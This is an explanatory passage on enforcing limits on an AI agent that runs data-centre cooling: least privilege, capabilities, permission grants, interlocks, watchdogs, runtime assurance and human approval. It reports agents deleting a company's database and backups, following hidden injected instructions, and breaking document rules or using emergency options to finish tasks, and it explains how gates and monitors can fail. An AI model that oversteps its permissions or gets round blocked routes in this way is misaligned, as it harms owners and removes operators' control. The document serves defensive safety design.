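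Some physical safety systems, such as gas panels, have a delay that can give someone time to abort a false release. The PocketOS database apparently had no such protection, and the agent deleted everything in nine seconds. But the delay helps only if the agent's command starts the panel's normal sequence, which the Idaho release skipped.

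## What does least privilege mean for an actuator?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups was able to because it had permission to delete both, although a routine task is unlikely to need either power. The usual remedy is least privilege, one of the design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 for computers shared by many people. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, they wrote that every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

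Least privilege limits the damage when a program goes wrong and leaves fewer possible causes to investigate. If an AI agent that controls cooling has never had access to the gas valve, investigators can probably rule out a direct command from that agent as the cause of an unexplained gas release.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended listing what a program may do instead of what it may not. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something useful, so people soon notice, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows something that should have been blocked, perhaps without anyone noticing. For example, if an installer blocks the fire panel's network address and a contractor later adds a second panel, the agent can reach the new one.

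Permissions can also help people who don't hold them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates this with a nearly true story from a computer company. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

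The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which one applied to each file. Its code had been correct until someone gave it the extra permission. Hardy's remedy is a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies one object and grants the right to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and would not have had one for the billing file.

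In a building, the gateway that translates an agent's commands can become a confused deputy. It uses its own authority to write to whatever device address it is given, even if the address came from a forged maintenance ticket. With capabilities, whoever approved the work would attach a token for a specific device, such as air handler 3, and the agent would have no token to present for any other device.

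### Why agents strain the rule

The minimum privileges an agent needs depend on its task, which may not be known until a user types it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app's developer knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs. An agent asked to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, needs to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. But by then it may have read text from outsiders, which could influence any new permissions that software derives from the conversation. Clearing the agent's memory between tasks avoids this but loses useful information.

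Developers often avoid the problem by giving an agent every tool it might need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created for one common connection standard between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

Limiting an agent's privileges should be easier for cooling, because the job is much the same every day and an engineer can list the necessary devices before installation. It becomes harder again when the owner lets the agent take requests in ordinary language, because a request like "Get hall B ready for the filter change" doesn't specify a device or a time limit.

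Surapani and colleagues call the missing piece an authorization envelope, an explicit record of the permitted operations, objects, recipients, time window and further delegation. If the agent writes its own envelope from the ticket, a forged ticket still produces a well-formed envelope. A building has few enough routine jobs for an engineer to write the envelopes in advance and let the agent choose among them.

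### Where authority can be narrowed

| Level | Example limit for the cooling agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | no function that reaches the fire panel | the agent misuses a fan function |
| Call | stop a fan only while another is running | it stops the wrong fan |
| Argument | air handlers 1 to 4, setpoints of 20–24°C | many small changes add up |
| Data | the ticket's device and time fields, without its free text | the fields themselves are false |
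| Delegation | the ticket agent can pass on a request, but not control of the fans | the receiving agent trusts a bad request |

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested a filter that gives each tool a risk label and hides risky tools from the agent until certain facts hold. For example, a tool for sending email appears only once the recipient has been confirmed. As long as the platform enforces the filter, hidden instructions can't make the agent call a tool that isn't available.

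The researchers used 80 simulated office tasks designed to make a dangerous tool look useful too early. Each task had three versions of a hidden instruction. With an earlier filter that ignored risk, all seven language models made the dangerous call in 25% of trials. With the new filter, none of them made it, and the models still completed every task that required a risky tool.

The identical 25% suggests that the test measured the filters more than the models. The earlier filter showed the dangerous tool too early in 20 of the 80 tasks, and every model called it every time, perhaps because the test forced models to choose a tool where possible. Iyer and Babu also wrote the tasks and the attacks. When they let the hidden instructions forge the required facts, a simulated agent that obeyed every available instruction again made the dangerous call in 25% of trials. The filter doesn't check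 arguments either, so an agent with a legitimate fan tool could still set a dangerous speed.

The method would need changes for physical equipment. In Iyer and Babu's model, actions can add facts, but those facts never expire. That may work for "recipient confirmed", but "the room is empty" stops being true when a technician walks in. In their benchmark, the tool that reads a file also establishes approval to delete it, though they specify that this approval must come from verified data or the user, never from the text itself. An installer who copied the pattern carelessly could treat an agent's reading of an alarm as approval to mute it.

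*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to data. In its design, a long-lived agent keeps the user's information and creates a temporary agent for each task, which gets only the data it needs and disappears afterwards, along with any hidden instructions it picked up. This suits personal data, but a cooling agent that can't see fire alarms or whether anyone is in the room may work against the safety equipment. Such an agent should generally have broad read access but narrow write access, and its inputs should exclude outsiders' free text where possible.

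Surapani and colleagues want an agent that delegates to another to pass on less authority than it has. They also want a new review whenever an agent's tools change, since an update to a building platform could give an agent approved only to control fans control of a power switch as well. They say one of the main unsolved problems is how to limit the combined effect of many permitted actions.

#### Least autonomy

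In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that reviewing one permission at a time misses what agents can do together. An agent that approves another agent's requests has power over equipment it can't operate itself. Parisel therefore maps which agents can influence each other, either by communicating directly or by writing something another agent reads. An agent's effective authority then includes the permissions of every agent it can influence, even indirectly. Such a map could have shown that the calendar part of Google's home assistant had authority over the windows.

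The map includes only links between permissions that are far enough apart in the organisation. If the smallest branch containing two resources is *D* levels below the top of the organisation's tree, the distance between them is

2^(−(2*D* + 1))

multiplied by a factor of 1 to 2 for sensitivity. Suppose that building services are one level down, with separate branches for cooling and fire below them. Two fans share the cooling branch, so their distance is 1/32 before the sensitivity factor. A fan and a gas valve share only building services, so theirs is 1/8.

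This measure doesn't work well for actuators. Reading a smoke detector and muting it use the same device, so the distance between them is zero. Parisel acknowledges that the measure ignores how severe an operation is. The tree also leaves out physical connections, such as the air that carries smoke from a rack past a fan to a detector. An engineer could add the room's air as a shared resource that the cooling agent changes and the detector samples. Parisel illustrates the theory with a hypothetical company, which shows how to do the calculation but not whether it would catch real failures.

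### What physical equipment adds

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) comes closer to physical control, with an example agent that manages electric vehicles. When a vehicle overheats, the agent can read its sensors and simulate what might happen. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent can reduce the vehicle's power, but only reversibly and within a cap. If any check fails, it takes no action and alerts a person. Nowaczyk says the design would suit data-centre operations with minor changes.

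The changes may be larger than that. If a check fails while an agent is running the cooling, the agent can't safely do nothing, so it has to hand the plant back to the ordinary controls. Reversibility depends on the effect of a command as well as the command itself. An agent can restart a fan, but that won't undo an abrupt server shutdown.

How long the fans can safely stay off depends on how fast the room heats up. The hypothetical server room described earlier warms by one degree every 50 seconds. If the servers can take a rise of at most 5 degrees, they reach that limit in 250 seconds, so permission to stop all the fans for ten minutes is in effect permission to shut down the servers. Doubling the servers' power halves the time to 125 seconds, so the owner has to recalculate the time limit whenever the load changes.

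The same command can also be more dangerous at one moment than at another. Releasing carbon dioxide into an empty room may cost money, but a minute later it could kill someone who has just walked in. A permanent "high risk" label on the release tool can't reflect that change.

Actuators also affect one another. At Microsoft's data centre, for example, the servers overheated because the air handlers had stopped. An engineer therefore needs to work out which safety responses depend on a device before giving an agent control of it. In a room protected by fire-suppression gas, an agent that controls the fans can blow the gas out unless the fire panel can override the agent.

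### Writing a grant for one device

A usable permission for an actuator has to specify seven things. The values here are invented, for the fan in air handler 3.

| Part of the grant | Example |
|---|---|
| Device | air handler 3 only |
| Direction | faster or slower, but not off |
| Range | 60–100% of full speed |
| Rate | at most 5 percentage points in any 10 minutes |
| Duration | no more than 2 hours a day below 80% |
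| Preconditions | no fire alarm, and airflow from air handler 4 confirmed in the last 10 seconds |
| Expiry | 18:00 today, when ordinary control resumes |

The rate limit has to cap the total change in speed over a period of time, not the change per command. If the agent could change the speed by 5 points per command, eight quick commands would take the fan from 100% to 60% almost at once. With the limit in the table, the same change takes at least 70 minutes, which gives staff time to notice. The owner also needs to set a minimum for total airflow, because the agent could slow four fans within the limits of each grant and still leave the room short of air.

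Neither raising nor lowering the fan speed is always safe. More air cools the servers, but it can also feed a fire or dilute the extinguishing gas. The grant therefore stops applying to changes in either direction during a fire alarm.

The expiry of a permission needs as much thought as the permission itself. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that withdrawing access immediately can severely disrupt whoever is using it. If a permission expires while an agent is running a fan at low speed, the fan may stay at that speed indefinitely unless the permission specifies what happens to the fan then.

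Saltzer and Schroeder also point out that to find out whether someone can reach a file, one must check their current access, whether they can change the access rules, and whether they can change who may change those rules. Similarly, an agent that can edit its own temperature limits is, in effect, not bound by them.

### Permission to inhibit

Ordinary read and write permissions don't distinguish between adjusting equipment and disabling a safety response. Muting a smoke detector may require only the same write permission, on the same system, as changing a fan speed. An agent should therefore need a separate permission to inhibit a safety response, even if it can already write to the device.

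People can easily underestimate how much muting reduces a fire response's reliability. Suppose the response has to work in 99% of fires, so it can fail in 1%. If fires were equally likely at any time, muting it for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, would use up that allowance even if the equipment never failed. But people usually mute detectors during work that produces dust, smoke or sparks, and some of that work can start fires. If fires were five times as likely during those hours, about 18 hours of muting would use up the same allowance.

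Someone still has to be able to mute detectors, because otherwise dust from work could trigger the gas release. A person on site who can see the work and keep watch for fire should do the muting. The agent can keep a list of muted detectors and remind staff when the work is due to finish. It shouldn't unmute them itself, since a technician may still be cutting metal below.

An agent can also inhibit a response even if it has no permission to mute anything. For example, it might restart fans that the panel has stopped, or keep resetting an alarm before the second zone responds. The grant has to explicitly prohibit these actions or, better, leave out the commands for them.

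### A permission table for the cooling agent

The following set of permissions would let the agent do its job in the data centre. The numbers are again only examples.

| Action | Allowed? | Condition or alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Read temperatures, alarms and room occupancy | yes | no ability to change them |
| Change temperature setpoints | yes | 20–24°C, at most 0.5°C in 10 minutes, never during a fire alarm |
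| Change fan speeds | yes | within a grant like the one above |
| Request an inspection | yes | staff decide whether anyone may enter |
| Cut power to a rack | only by request | a person approves |
| Restart fans after a fire shutdown | never | staff do this once the panel permits it |
| Release gas | never | the panel or a manual release station |
| Abort or delay a release | never | a person at the hold switch |
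| Mute, disable or reset fire detection | never | an authorised person on site |
| Change its own permissions | never | the engineer responsible for the system |

Even requesting an inspection can have physical consequences. If the agent sends a guard to check a smoking rack just as the second detector responds, the guard may walk into the gas. The request should go to staff who can see the panel's status and, for a carbon dioxide system, lock out the gas before anyone enters.

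### When is it worth acting?

A simple calculation shows how much evidence a safety response needs. Let *p* be the probability that there is a fire, L_miss the loss from failing to act in a real fire, and L_false the loss from acting without one. Acting has the lower expected loss if

*p* × L_miss > (1 − *p*) × L_false

which is the same as

*p* > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

As an invented example, suppose missing a fire is a loss of 20 units and mistakenly releasing gas into an empty room is a loss of 1. Releasing gas then has the lower expected loss only when the probability of fire is above 1/21, or 4.8%. If the only change is that people are in the room, which raises the loss from a mistaken release to 100, the threshold rises to 100/120, or 83%.

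Now suppose a detector responds to 99% of fires and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day, in a room with a 1 in 10,000 chance of fire each day. The probability that an alarm is real is

(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 9%

About ten out of eleven alarms are false, even though the detector looks very accurate. On these figures, one alarm is enough to justify a release if the room is definitely empty, but far from enough if people are inside.

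The same threshold applies to cancelling a release. In the empty room, aborting is right only if the chance of fire is below 4.8%, so an agent would need to be more than 95% sure that there is no fire. After that alarm, it could correctly be 91% sure, which is not enough to justify aborting.

The result also depends on the probability *q* that someone is in the room, which makes the expected loss from a false release 1 + 99*q*. With a 9% chance of fire, releasing the gas is worthwhile only if *q* is below about 1%. An occupancy sensor that sometimes misses a person sitting still behind a rack may not be accurate enough.

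A second detector helps, but less so when the two share causes of false alarms. If their false alarms were independent, an alarm from both would mean a 99% chance of fire. If 5% of each detector's false alarms have a shared cause, as in the earlier two-zone example, the chance is only about 66%, which is still below the threshold for an occupied room.

#### What the calculation leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is the harm that releasing gas does during a real fire. Carbon dioxide harms people whether or not there is a fire. If releasing it into an occupied room does 100 units of harm either way and missing the fire does 20, releasing it is never worthwhile, however certain the fire is. The 83% threshold makes sense only if people can survive exposure to the extinguishing agent during a real fire, or if the fire would otherwise do far more harm to them.

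The formula also allows only two choices. In practice, staff could inspect the rack, shut it down or wait ten seconds for another reading, although a fire may grow in the meantime. The daily chance of a false alarm also varies, rising when builders cut concrete next door. And someone has to put a number on a human life, which many owners will be reluctant to do.

The calculation can show that a release is justified, but that doesn't mean an AI should have the authority to order it. A fixed panel can apply the same threshold through its voting rule, and a forged ticket listing the room as empty can't affect the result.

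### When a limit blocks a rescue

Tight limits can stop an agent from saving a life. Suppose both detectors are in alarm, the gas countdown is running, and the agent's camera shows a technician lying unconscious in the room. Under the permission table, the agent may not hold back the gas, even though that is the right decision with a 66% chance of fire and a threshold of 83%. If the gas is carbon dioxide, holding it back would be right even if the fire were certain.

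In Iyer and Babu's test, limits also blocked useful work without adding protection. With one setting badly tuned, half of the tasks that needed a risky tool failed, yet the filter stopped no more attacks than the well-tuned version. The filter also plans the steps to each goal, and the bad setting gave too little weight to risk, so the filter picked a shortcut through a risky tool that it then had to withhold, instead of the longer route through proper authorisation.

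Overly tight limits may not last, either. Zhang and colleagues warn that people tend to disable security measures that are too burdensome. Saltzer and Schroeder described their own principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a designer may break one after checking that the risk is acceptable.

A separate interlock is a better way to protect the unconscious technician than giving the agent a general power to abort. An occupancy sensor could hold back the gas directly, even if the agent were offline or misled. However, a sensor stuck on "occupied" would block the gas in every fire until someone noticed. If the owner still wants the agent to help, a narrow exception could let it extend the countdown once per alarm, by 30 seconds, to give a person time to take over. At worst, misuse would then let a fire burn for 30 seconds longer, which is much easier to accept than an unlimited delay.

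Neither solution covers an emergency that nobody foresaw. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that people soon notice a wrongly refused permission is also weaker here, because a permission needed only in emergencies may go untested for years. Owners can find some missing permissions through drills, but not all of them. They have to weigh the risk of withholding authority against the harm the same authority could do when there is no emergency.

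The case for letting an agent warn people is much stronger. If a false warning does 0.1 units of harm and a missed fire still does 20, the threshold is only about 0.5%. It would be reasonable to let an agent call the control room or sound an evacuation alarm on much weaker evidence than a gas release needs, as long as the alarm doesn't also stop the fans or cut the power. False warnings would do more harm if they were frequent, because people would start to ignore them.

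## How can the limits be enforced outside the AI?

The cooling agent is allowed to change fan speeds within set limits but never to restart the fans after a fire shutdown. To enforce this, a mechanism between the agent and the fan motor has to block prohibited commands, even when the agent is mistaken, misled or no longer running. The methods for this come mostly from industrial control and aviation. The evidence about AI agents comes from simulated office work and scientific laboratories, and none of it involves fire equipment.

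### Why a prompt is not an interlock

An interlock makes an action impossible unless stated conditions hold. If the fire panel opens a switch in a fan's power supply, the fan can't run, whatever command a computer sends. An instruction in a prompt is only text that a language model reads along with its task, any maintenance ticket and earlier results, so it makes some actions less likely but can't rule them out.

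*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks in seven simulated organisations. In each of 97 scenarios, a model could finish its task only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that still lacked a second signature. The correct response was to leave the task unfinished and report back.

| Where the rule appeared | Rule broken | Rule broken when told to keep going |
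|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The models had rarely overlooked the rule. Among models told to keep going, 98.3% of violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared in text the model read. In a sample of those runs, the model had usually written the rule down before breaking it.

The model most often got around a rule by using an emergency option after the normal route was blocked. Building controls have emergency options too, such as a manual override for smoke extraction. An agent may use one just to finish its task, so an external check has to confirm, independently of the agent, that there is an emergency.

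These rates apply only to situations designed to make the task conflict with the rule, so they don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work. The rates also varied by model. When instructed to keep going, the best model broke document rules in 1.0% of runs and the worst in 89.7%.

An AI agent can become less likely to follow a prohibition over a long session, even when nothing conflicts with it. Gamage (2026) ran scripted sessions of server troubleshooting in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*. One model's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, although it always included a required incident number. Another model followed the ban throughout. A ban on bullet points is a weak stand-in for a safety rule, but the result suggests that an agent can appear obedient while violating a prohibition.

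Reminding an AI of its limits helps but does not prevent every violation. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), agents sometimes broke constraints that the researchers had repeated at every step. A separate monitor reduced violations by predicting them and intervening. A model's review of its own conduct may come too late. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), models often judged their own actions unethical after carrying them out.

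Some limits are much easier to enforce outside the model. Every model tested in *CCTU* (2026) broke constraints on tool use in more than half of the test cases, often by making too many calls. A counter outside the model can enforce a limit on the number of calls exactly.

Clear instructions are still worth having because they reduce how often the outer limits are needed. Suppose an agent meets 100 conflicts a year between its task and a rule, and an external check misses 1% of forbidden commands. If the agent breaks the rule in 43.6% of conflicts, a forbidden command gets through about once in 2.3 years. If it breaks the rule in 8.5%, one gets through about once in 12 years. The 43.6% and 8.5% rates come from the office tasks, and the other numbers are invented.

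### Layers of enforcement

The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, uses AI agents to help run instruments that a wrong command could damage. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), Du, Yin and colleagues recommend treating such an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller".

They want physical limits, such as how far and how fast a motor may move, set in the device's firmware (its built-in software) or in the control system. Where that isn't possible, the limits belong in the fixed code of the agent's tools. A request outside the limits should fail closed, meaning it is blocked. Existing protection systems and human operators always take precedence over the agent.

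The same approach gives the data centre five layers, listed here from the equipment upward.

| Layer | What it stops | What it misses | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical or hard-wired limit | a forbidden movement, whichever program commands it | hazards nobody designed it for | it may stay stuck, unnoticed until someone needs it |
| Independent safety controller | a dangerous condition, whatever the cause | conditions its sensors don't measure | it acts needlessly or not at all |
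| Gateway with named channels | writes to anything not on its list | bad values on listed channels, and other routes | the agent loses access, or a faulty list allows too much |
| Gate on each call | wrong values, bad timing, too many commands | false or outdated data | it refuses everything, or lets bad commands through |
| Watchdog | lasting effects of an agent that has stopped | an agent that is running but wrong | the agent's last command stays in force |

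#### Limits in the equipment

A hard-wired limit works even if every computer above it is faulty, but it can't adapt to circumstances. For example, a metal stop that keeps an air damper at least 20% open protects the servers from any command to cut off their air. But it also prevents the damper from closing fully when the room has to hold extinguishing gas.

The wiring determines what happens when such a limit fails. Suppose a relay lets the fans run only while it receives current from the fire panel. A broken wire then stops the fans, just as some industrial circuits stop a plant when they lose power. If the relay instead needed current to stop the fans, a broken wire would go unnoticed until a gas release, when the fans would keep running. The first arrangement is better if the servers can shut down properly when their cooling stops.

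Limits in firmware are easier to change than metal stops, which is both useful and risky, so the agent must not be able to update the firmware.

#### An independent safety controller

An independent safety controller responds to conditions in the room, so it doesn't have to identify the command that caused a problem. If the room overheats, it can start the fans or cut power to the racks, whether the cause is the agent, a broken fan belt or several harmless-looking commands that together cause overheating. Like a safety instrumented system, it has to be separate from the ordinary control system, and the agent must not be able to write to any part of it.

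The agent can still influence what the controller measures. If it directs cold air past the controller's temperature sensor, racks elsewhere can overheat unnoticed. The sensors therefore have to be placed where heat would do harm, even if another position is easier to wire.

#### A gateway that exposes only named channels

The Advanced Photon Source runs on EPICS, control software that gives every reading and setting its own named channel. Du and colleagues recommend a separate EPICS gateway for agents. It would expose only selected channels, read-only by default, and allow writing only to those a task requires. These limits would apply whichever program was running, even if the agent's code changed.

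The paper recommends the gateway but doesn't report one in use. The facility's accelerator uses something similar. Its control system has a few million channels, and agents mostly only read data from them. A gate checks any write against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each one. Engineers can review this list because it is short, whereas a complete list of forbidden channels would have millions of entries.

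Basic Modbus messages don't identify their sender, so it also helps to give the agent a gateway that only it uses. Anything that comes through that gateway must have come from the agent, so the owner can log and limit the agent's traffic separately.

The gateway protects the equipment only if the network blocks every other route to it from the agent's computer. If the gateway fails, the agent can neither read from the equipment nor write to it, which is harmless only if the ordinary controls keep the plant running without the agent.

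#### A gate on each call

The gateway controls which channels an agent can reach, and the gate checks whether a particular command is acceptable at that moment. A deterministic gate uses fixed rules, so the same command under the same conditions always gets the same result.

At the Advanced Photon Source, one such check comes from the Queue Server, a program that runs experiments one at a time. An agent can read a motor's position during an experiment, but the server rejects any command to move the motor because that command needs the slot the experiment occupies.

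Du and colleagues point out two gaps. The server can't detect commands that bypass it, such as those from an operator moving the motor by hand. The tool server that passes the agent's requests to the Queue Server doesn't require a person's approval, because its designers left that to the software that runs the agent. If that software doesn't require approval either, the equipment moves without any review. Whenever one layer relies on another for a check, someone has to test that the other layer performs it.

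To prevent conflicting commands, Du and colleagues want every program that can move an instrument to share a lock that only one program can hold at a time. The lock records which program holds it and expires safely if that program fails. An operator can also revoke it.

They also prefer tools that carry out a whole procedure. An agent that needs an image should call one image tool and specify the location, instead of moving motors and opening shutters itself. In the data centre, a "prepare air handler 3 for a filter change" tool could start air handler 4, wait until air is flowing from it and only then stop air handler 3. The code would then include a condition previously found only in the maintenance ticket.

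#### Watchdogs

A watchdog is a timer that the agent must keep resetting with a regular signal, or heartbeat. If the signal stops, the watchdog withdraws the agent's authority and returns the equipment to its ordinary controls. Without a watchdog, if the agent slowed a fan and then crashed, the fan could stay slow indefinitely. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software for robots that includes heartbeat monitoring, along with limits in the robots themselves.

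The designer has to choose how many missed heartbeats to tolerate. Suppose the agent sends one every 5 seconds and the network randomly loses 1% of them:

| Missed in a row before withdrawal | Delay | False withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 seconds | nearly 2 a day |
| 3 | 15 seconds | 1 in about 58 days |
| 4 | 20 seconds | 1 in about 16 years |

Real networks tend to lose signals in bursts, so false withdrawals would be more frequent than this. Waiting for a fourth missed heartbeat takes 5 more seconds. The hypothetical server room used earlier warms by one degree every 50 seconds without fans, so it would warm by only 0.1 degrees in that time.

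A heartbeat shows only that some part of the agent's software is running. The agent may have stopped receiving temperature readings and be acting on old ones. Du and colleagues similarly say that monitoring for agents that look after computer networks should distinguish a process that is merely running from one that is still collecting evidence. The cooling agent should therefore send a heartbeat only if it has recently received a new temperature reading.

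An agent that reconnects after an outage has to find out which of its commands took effect before resuming its old plan, because the equipment may have carried out a command even if the agent never received a reply.

### Runtime assurance: when a trusted controller takes over

A gate that only refuses commands can't help if the room is already overheating. Runtime assurance adds a trusted backup controller that takes over before the equipment reaches a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the main controller can be a person, a neural network or anything else, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how that controller works.

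In the simplest version, a monitor predicts what the proposed command would do over the next short interval. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule, which in words is:

- if the predicted state is in the safe set, pass the command on unchanged
- otherwise, send the backup controller's command

A state belongs to the safe set only if the backup controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. This excludes some states that are currently within limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but braking can't prevent the crash.

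In the server room, suppose that the air must never exceed 32°C and that the backup controller responds by restarting the fans, which takes 60 seconds to have any effect. Without fans, the room warms by 0.02 degrees a second, or 1.2 degrees in that minute. With the fans stopped, the safe set is therefore every temperature up to

32 − 60 × 0.02 = 30.8°C

At 31°C the room is still within its 32°C limit, but the backup controller can no longer keep it there. The monitor also has to allow for the time between checks and for sensor error. If it checks every 10 seconds, the room can warm by 0.2 degrees between checks. If its sensor can also read 0.5 degrees too low, the monitor has to take over at a reading of 30.1°C.

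The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. If the owner doubles the servers' power, the room warms twice as fast, and the correct takeover point drops to 28.7°C. A monitor still set to 30.1°C could let the room reach 33.4°C, even though it was working as designed.

#### Handing control back

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of ending a takeover. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the state is safe again, while a latched system keeps the backup in control until a specified release condition is met.

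With an unlatched system, the agent could repeatedly stop the fans, lose control and regain it once the room had cooled, much as MCAS kept restarting on the 737 MAX. For the cooling agent, a latched takeover that ends only after staff have found the cause is safer, and it causes little disruption because the ordinary controls can run the plant in the meantime.

#### When the backup is the wrong response

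During a gas release, restarting the fans would blow the gas out of the room, so the backup controller needs another response, such as shutting the servers down. If the shutdown takes 3 minutes and the servers give off full heat throughout, the room warms by 3.6 degrees. The shutdown must therefore begin before the air reaches 28.4°C, which takes 220 seconds from a starting temperature of 24°C.

With runtime assurance, engineers don't have to verify the monitor and backup again each time the AI changes. This would suit a cooling agent like the one at the Trane sites, which retrained every day. Engineers do have to verify both parts again when the room changes.

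### Two requests through all the layers

Suppose the agent asks to slow fan 3 from 90% to 86% during normal operation. Later, the fire panel releases gas and stops the fans. The temperature rises, so the agent asks to run fan 3 at 80%.

| Layer | Slow the fan to 86% | Run the fan at 80% after a gas release |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | passes: the last heartbeat was 3 seconds ago | passes for the same reason |
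| Gate | passes: speed, rate of change, airflow and alarm status are all acceptable | refuses: the fire panel is in alarm |
| Gateway | passes: the fan's speed is a listed channel | would pass |
| Temperature monitor | passes: the room will stay cool enough | would pass: more air means more cooling |
| Fire panel's relay | closed, so the fan has power and slows down | open, so the fan could not run |

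Only two of the five layers would stop the second request. If the gate had an outdated alarm status, only the relay would stop it. An owner who counted five layers would greatly overestimate the protection, because three of them have nothing to do with gas.

After the last layer passes the first request, the agent still needs an airflow reading to confirm the result. Liu and colleagues describe a robot hand that closes on empty air while every layer of its software reports success.

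In Lee and colleagues' test, models often turned to an emergency option once the normal one was blocked, so an agent may look for another way after the gate refuses a request. The gate should alert staff to repeated refusals, and it could suspend the agent's write access after the third.

### When can a person decide?

Requiring a person's approval can fail as a safeguard because the person may be too slow, too busy or too trusting. The evidence below comes from individual cases and measurements from related work rather than trials of people approving an AI's physical commands, so it shows how approval can fail but not how often.

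#### Enough time

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned the pilot, and his instructor called three times over the radio, but he couldn't respond. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

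That system used fixed logic, and a single rescue doesn't show how often the system might intervene needlessly. But the rescue illustrates that more warnings can't help someone who is unable to act, such as a night guard who is away from the desk.

Whether there is time for human approval depends on how quickly harm becomes irreversible. Suppose a person needs 45 seconds to notice a request and 60 seconds to check it, and the fans then take another 60 seconds to have an effect, for a total of 165 seconds. The servers in the hypothetical server room can tolerate a rise of 5 degrees, which takes 250 seconds at normal load, so there is enough time. At double load the same rise takes only 125 seconds, and the fans would take effect too late.

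Fixed logic has to act first whenever a person's answer might come too late. A person can still decide what happens afterwards, such as when to restart the fans after a gas release or whether to restore the agent's authority.

#### Too many requests

In Lee and colleagues' test, models told to keep going made a median of 41 tool calls per run, compared with 22 otherwise. If a person had to approve every call and each approval took a minute, one task would take 41 minutes to supervise. Most people would soon stop reading the requests. Google's operators had already found it too laborious to carry out an AI's cooling recommendations by hand.

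Owners have to reserve human approval for the few actions that need it. Du and colleagues recommend it for consequential or irreversible instrument actions. Osprey, a framework for AI agents in control rooms (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025), requires approval for writing to the control system but not for reading data. The software pauses before anything takes effect and shows the operator the proposed plan or code to approve, edit or reject.

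Operators can also type a short command to change the approval settings while Osprey is running. This is convenient when requests pile up, but that is also when people are most tempted to switch approval off. The most dangerous actions should have an approval requirement that nobody can relax from the chat window.

#### Too much trust

An approver who never checks anything can still have an excellent record. If one request in 500 is harmful, someone who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time. This makes it hard for an owner to act on the cybersecurity agencies' warning about overreliance on AI by monitoring normal operation alone. The owner could occasionally insert harmful test requests, with the equipment disconnected, and count how many the approvers catch.

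Approvers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent reports that a room is empty, the approval screen should show the occupancy sensor's reading. Even that may not be enough if an attacker controls the screen, which a model in Booz Allen's laboratory was able to do.

An approval can also go out of date. For example, a technician might enter a room 20 minutes after someone approved a test there. Du and colleagues want each approval tied to a specific target, change and set of conditions under which it is valid, and they want the software to check these again just before acting. The system also must not treat approval of an earlier action as permission for a new one.

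### When the gate is wrong

Gates can also fail. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes how a system can keep running normally, with high confidence, while acting on a false picture of the world. In its example, a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 metres a second needs 0.95 metres of clear floor: 0.3 to react, 0.45 to brake and 0.2 as a margin. If something blocks its view and it can confirm only 0.8 metres, it should not proceed. But if the gate relies on an old map that shows more space, it will let the robot go.

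#### Stale and missing data

A gate can protect itself by assuming the worst that its data allow. Or gives a general form of this rule, in which the gate approves an action only if it would be safe in every state the world might plausibly be in. Suppose the latest temperature reading is 29.5°C but 90 seconds old, and the fans may have stopped since. The room could by now have reached

29.5 + 90 × 0.02 = 31.3°C

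The gate should therefore refuse to slow the fans, although the reading itself is below the takeover point of 30.1°C.

An empty list of fire alarms can mean that there is no fire or that the connection to the panel has broken. The gate should therefore require a recent "normal" signal from the panel before it accepts that there is no alarm.

A gate that blocks any action it can't verify as safe may block a necessary one. If its sensor fails on a hot day, the gate would also stop the agent from speeding up the fans. Failing closed is safe only if another controller can take over.

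#### States and rules that nobody foresaw

A gate can also have perfect data but the wrong rules. Its designer may not have considered that someone would prop the door open, or an electrician may have swapped the labels of two fans. Runtime assurance has the same problem, because its safe set is based on the same people's understanding of the room.

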